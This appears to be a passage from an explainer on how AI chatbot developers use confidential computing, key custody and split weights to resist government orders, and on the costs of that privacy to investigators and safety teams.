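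Meta acknowledges other weak points. The memory on its Nvidia chips is not encrypted, and neither are the links between chips when a large model needs several of them. Meta considers both hard to exploit because the data moves so quickly. It keeps a log of authorised servers, which should make it harder to use a key stolen from a machine elsewhere. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks by people with special access to its servers.

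Meta's threat model excludes collusion by the hardware makers. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so these systems probably protect users better against a host state than against the US government. If a US agency could make AMD certify a fake machine as genuine, phones might accept it, although the machine's software would still need an entry in the log. No such order is publicly known.

### Can a developer lock up its own weights?

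A developer can delete a chat after answering it, but it needs to keep the model's weights to serve customers, test the model and train the next version. Most available protections for weights are designed to stop thieves.

**Keys held in hardware.** A developer can encrypt its weights and keep the key in a chip that never reveals it. The chip releases the weights only to a protected machine running approved software, so someone who copies the encrypted files cannot use them. But the developer decides which software to approve, so a court could order it to approve a program that exports the weights. Similarly, the email provider Lavabit could not have handed over a key locked in such a chip, but a court could still have ordered it to use the chip to decrypt messages.

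Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. These controls help against a single engineer recruited by a spy agency, but they do little against a legal order, because the company can tell both people to approve.

**Custody split between countries.** A developer could divide the key among people in different countries, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people must be able to recover it. The developer draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 4, at each step. It gives the first three points, 11, 15 and 19, to people in San Francisco, London and Zurich. Any two of them can work out the line and trace it back to 7. One person cannot, because a line from any starting number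 could pass through that person's point. Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

A US court could jail the person in San Francisco for refusing to help, but would still need someone abroad. The arrangement has several problems, however:

- If the developer's contracts let it recall the foreign shares, a court might find that it controls them and order it to do so.
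- Britain and Switzerland could together recover the key without the developer's consent, if they compelled both foreign holders.
- Every machine that runs the model needs the complete weights or a share of them in readable form. The split key protects stored copies but not the ones in use.

Microsoft tried a related arrangement in Germany, where a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to the data centres that held customer data. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018. No AI developer is publicly known to have split custody of its weights between countries.

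In theory, a developer could split the running model instead, with half of its layers in California and half in London. A thousand-word answer takes about 1,300 tokens, or pieces of words, and each would require a round trip between the two sites. At about a tenth of a second each, the round trips would add more than two minutes to the answer. The developer would also need to train the model without ever putting the halves together.

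### Four designs against four orders

The table assumes that a court in the developer's home state has already found each order lawful.

| Design | Past chats | Future chats | Altered software | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention (in use for some businesses) | Nothing to give, apart from exceptions such as flagged images | Developer can start saving them | Developer can comply in secret | Developer can comply |
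| Records and keys held by the customer (being introduced) | Order must go to the customer or its cloud host | Developer can copy them as the model reads them | Developer can comply in secret | Developer can comply |
| Confidential computing with a public log (in use at Apple and Meta) | Nothing on the server, though the user's phone may hold a copy | Requires new software or an attack on the hardware | Server changes appear in the log, but app changes may not | Developer can comply if it keeps another copy |
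| Key to the weights split between countries (only proposed) | No protection | No protection | No protection | Stored copies need help from abroad, but running copies don't |

The phone app is probably the easiest way around confidential computing, because it handles the user's words before encrypting them and is usually written by the company that runs the service. If a court ordered Meta to add a function that copied a suspect's prompts, the server could pass every check while the phone sent the copy elsewhere. Meta would have to either send the altered app to everyone and activate the function on one phone, or get Apple or Google to deliver the app to that phone alone. WhatsApp can produce a report of what a user has sent for private processing, but an altered app could falsify it.

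If the company changed the server under a secret order, the change would appear in the log, and a government might argue that the entry broke a gag order. No court is publicly known to have decided this question. The company could reply that it logs every version and that the entry doesn't mention a government. This argument is stronger than the one for a warrant canary, because the company would be following its normal practice and not signaling a particular demand. But the court might then order the company to stop using the log, and phones would not connect until the company also changed the app.

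### Can a state forbid such a service?

A company that cannot read a chat has a good defence against a warrant for it, but the state may be able to order the company to redesign its service. Apple stopped offering its encrypted backups to new British users after it received a technical capability notice. The Home Secretary could try to use such a notice to make an AI developer maintain access to its protected machines. Canada's Bill C-22 could have a similar effect, unless providing that access would create a systemic vulnerability. Australian law gives a developer a clearer defence because it bars the government from requiring companies to build new decryption capabilities.

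No general US statute requires a chatbot company to keep its users' chats readable, and courts have not settled whether they could use the All Writs Act to order a redesign. Congress could pass such a requirement, though companies would probably challenge it as compelled speech. A developer faces less legal risk if it redesigns its service before any order arrives, because it could be held in contempt for deleting chats that a court had told it to preserve.

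A state can also block a service. Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016 after the company failed to produce data for criminal investigations. Higher courts lifted the blocks within days, partly because tens of millions of people were affected. An AI developer with fewer users might get less sympathy. A developer could leave a foreign market to avoid changing its design, but it could not escape its home state's jurisdiction so easily.

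### What privacy costs investigators and safety teams

A developer that cannot see its users' chats has more trouble stopping people from misusing its models. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each may look harmless or fail on its own, so Anthropic argues that it has to store them for a while to detect the pattern. The company also looks for stolen passwords and for espionage campaigns that spread their work over many accounts.

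Automated checks can run inside the protected machine and refuse dangerous requests. Cross-Border Data Forum sums up Meta's position as "cannot read, cannot moderate", although automated moderation continues inside the machine. Automated systems make mistakes, and Barczentewicz notes that human review becomes more difficult, but he still thinks Meta made the right choice. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic are introducing for businesses send warnings to the customer, whose staff can read the chats. This works for a bank with a security department, but not if the customer is using the service to commit crimes.

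These systems also reveal a small amount of information about users. OpenAI receives the type of activity its system flagged, but not the chat itself. If a government could choose what the system flagged, it could learn which accounts had discussed a subject without reading their chats. Users therefore have to trust the company's list of categories as well as its encryption.

Sealing a service also deprives police of evidence. Witley reported that when Google changed how it stored location data, officers and others warned that some cases might take longer or go unsolved. If the administrator of the dark-web sites in the Homeland Security case had used a service like Incognito Chat, a search of the company's servers would not have found his prompts. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but generally does not require them to look for it, so a sealed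 service may produce fewer reports.

Investigators could still seize a suspect's phone or laptop, as the FBI did in the Grok case, obtain account records, or get a warrant to hack his device. These methods take more work per person, so mass searches would be harder, but police with little money or technical skill would also solve fewer cases.
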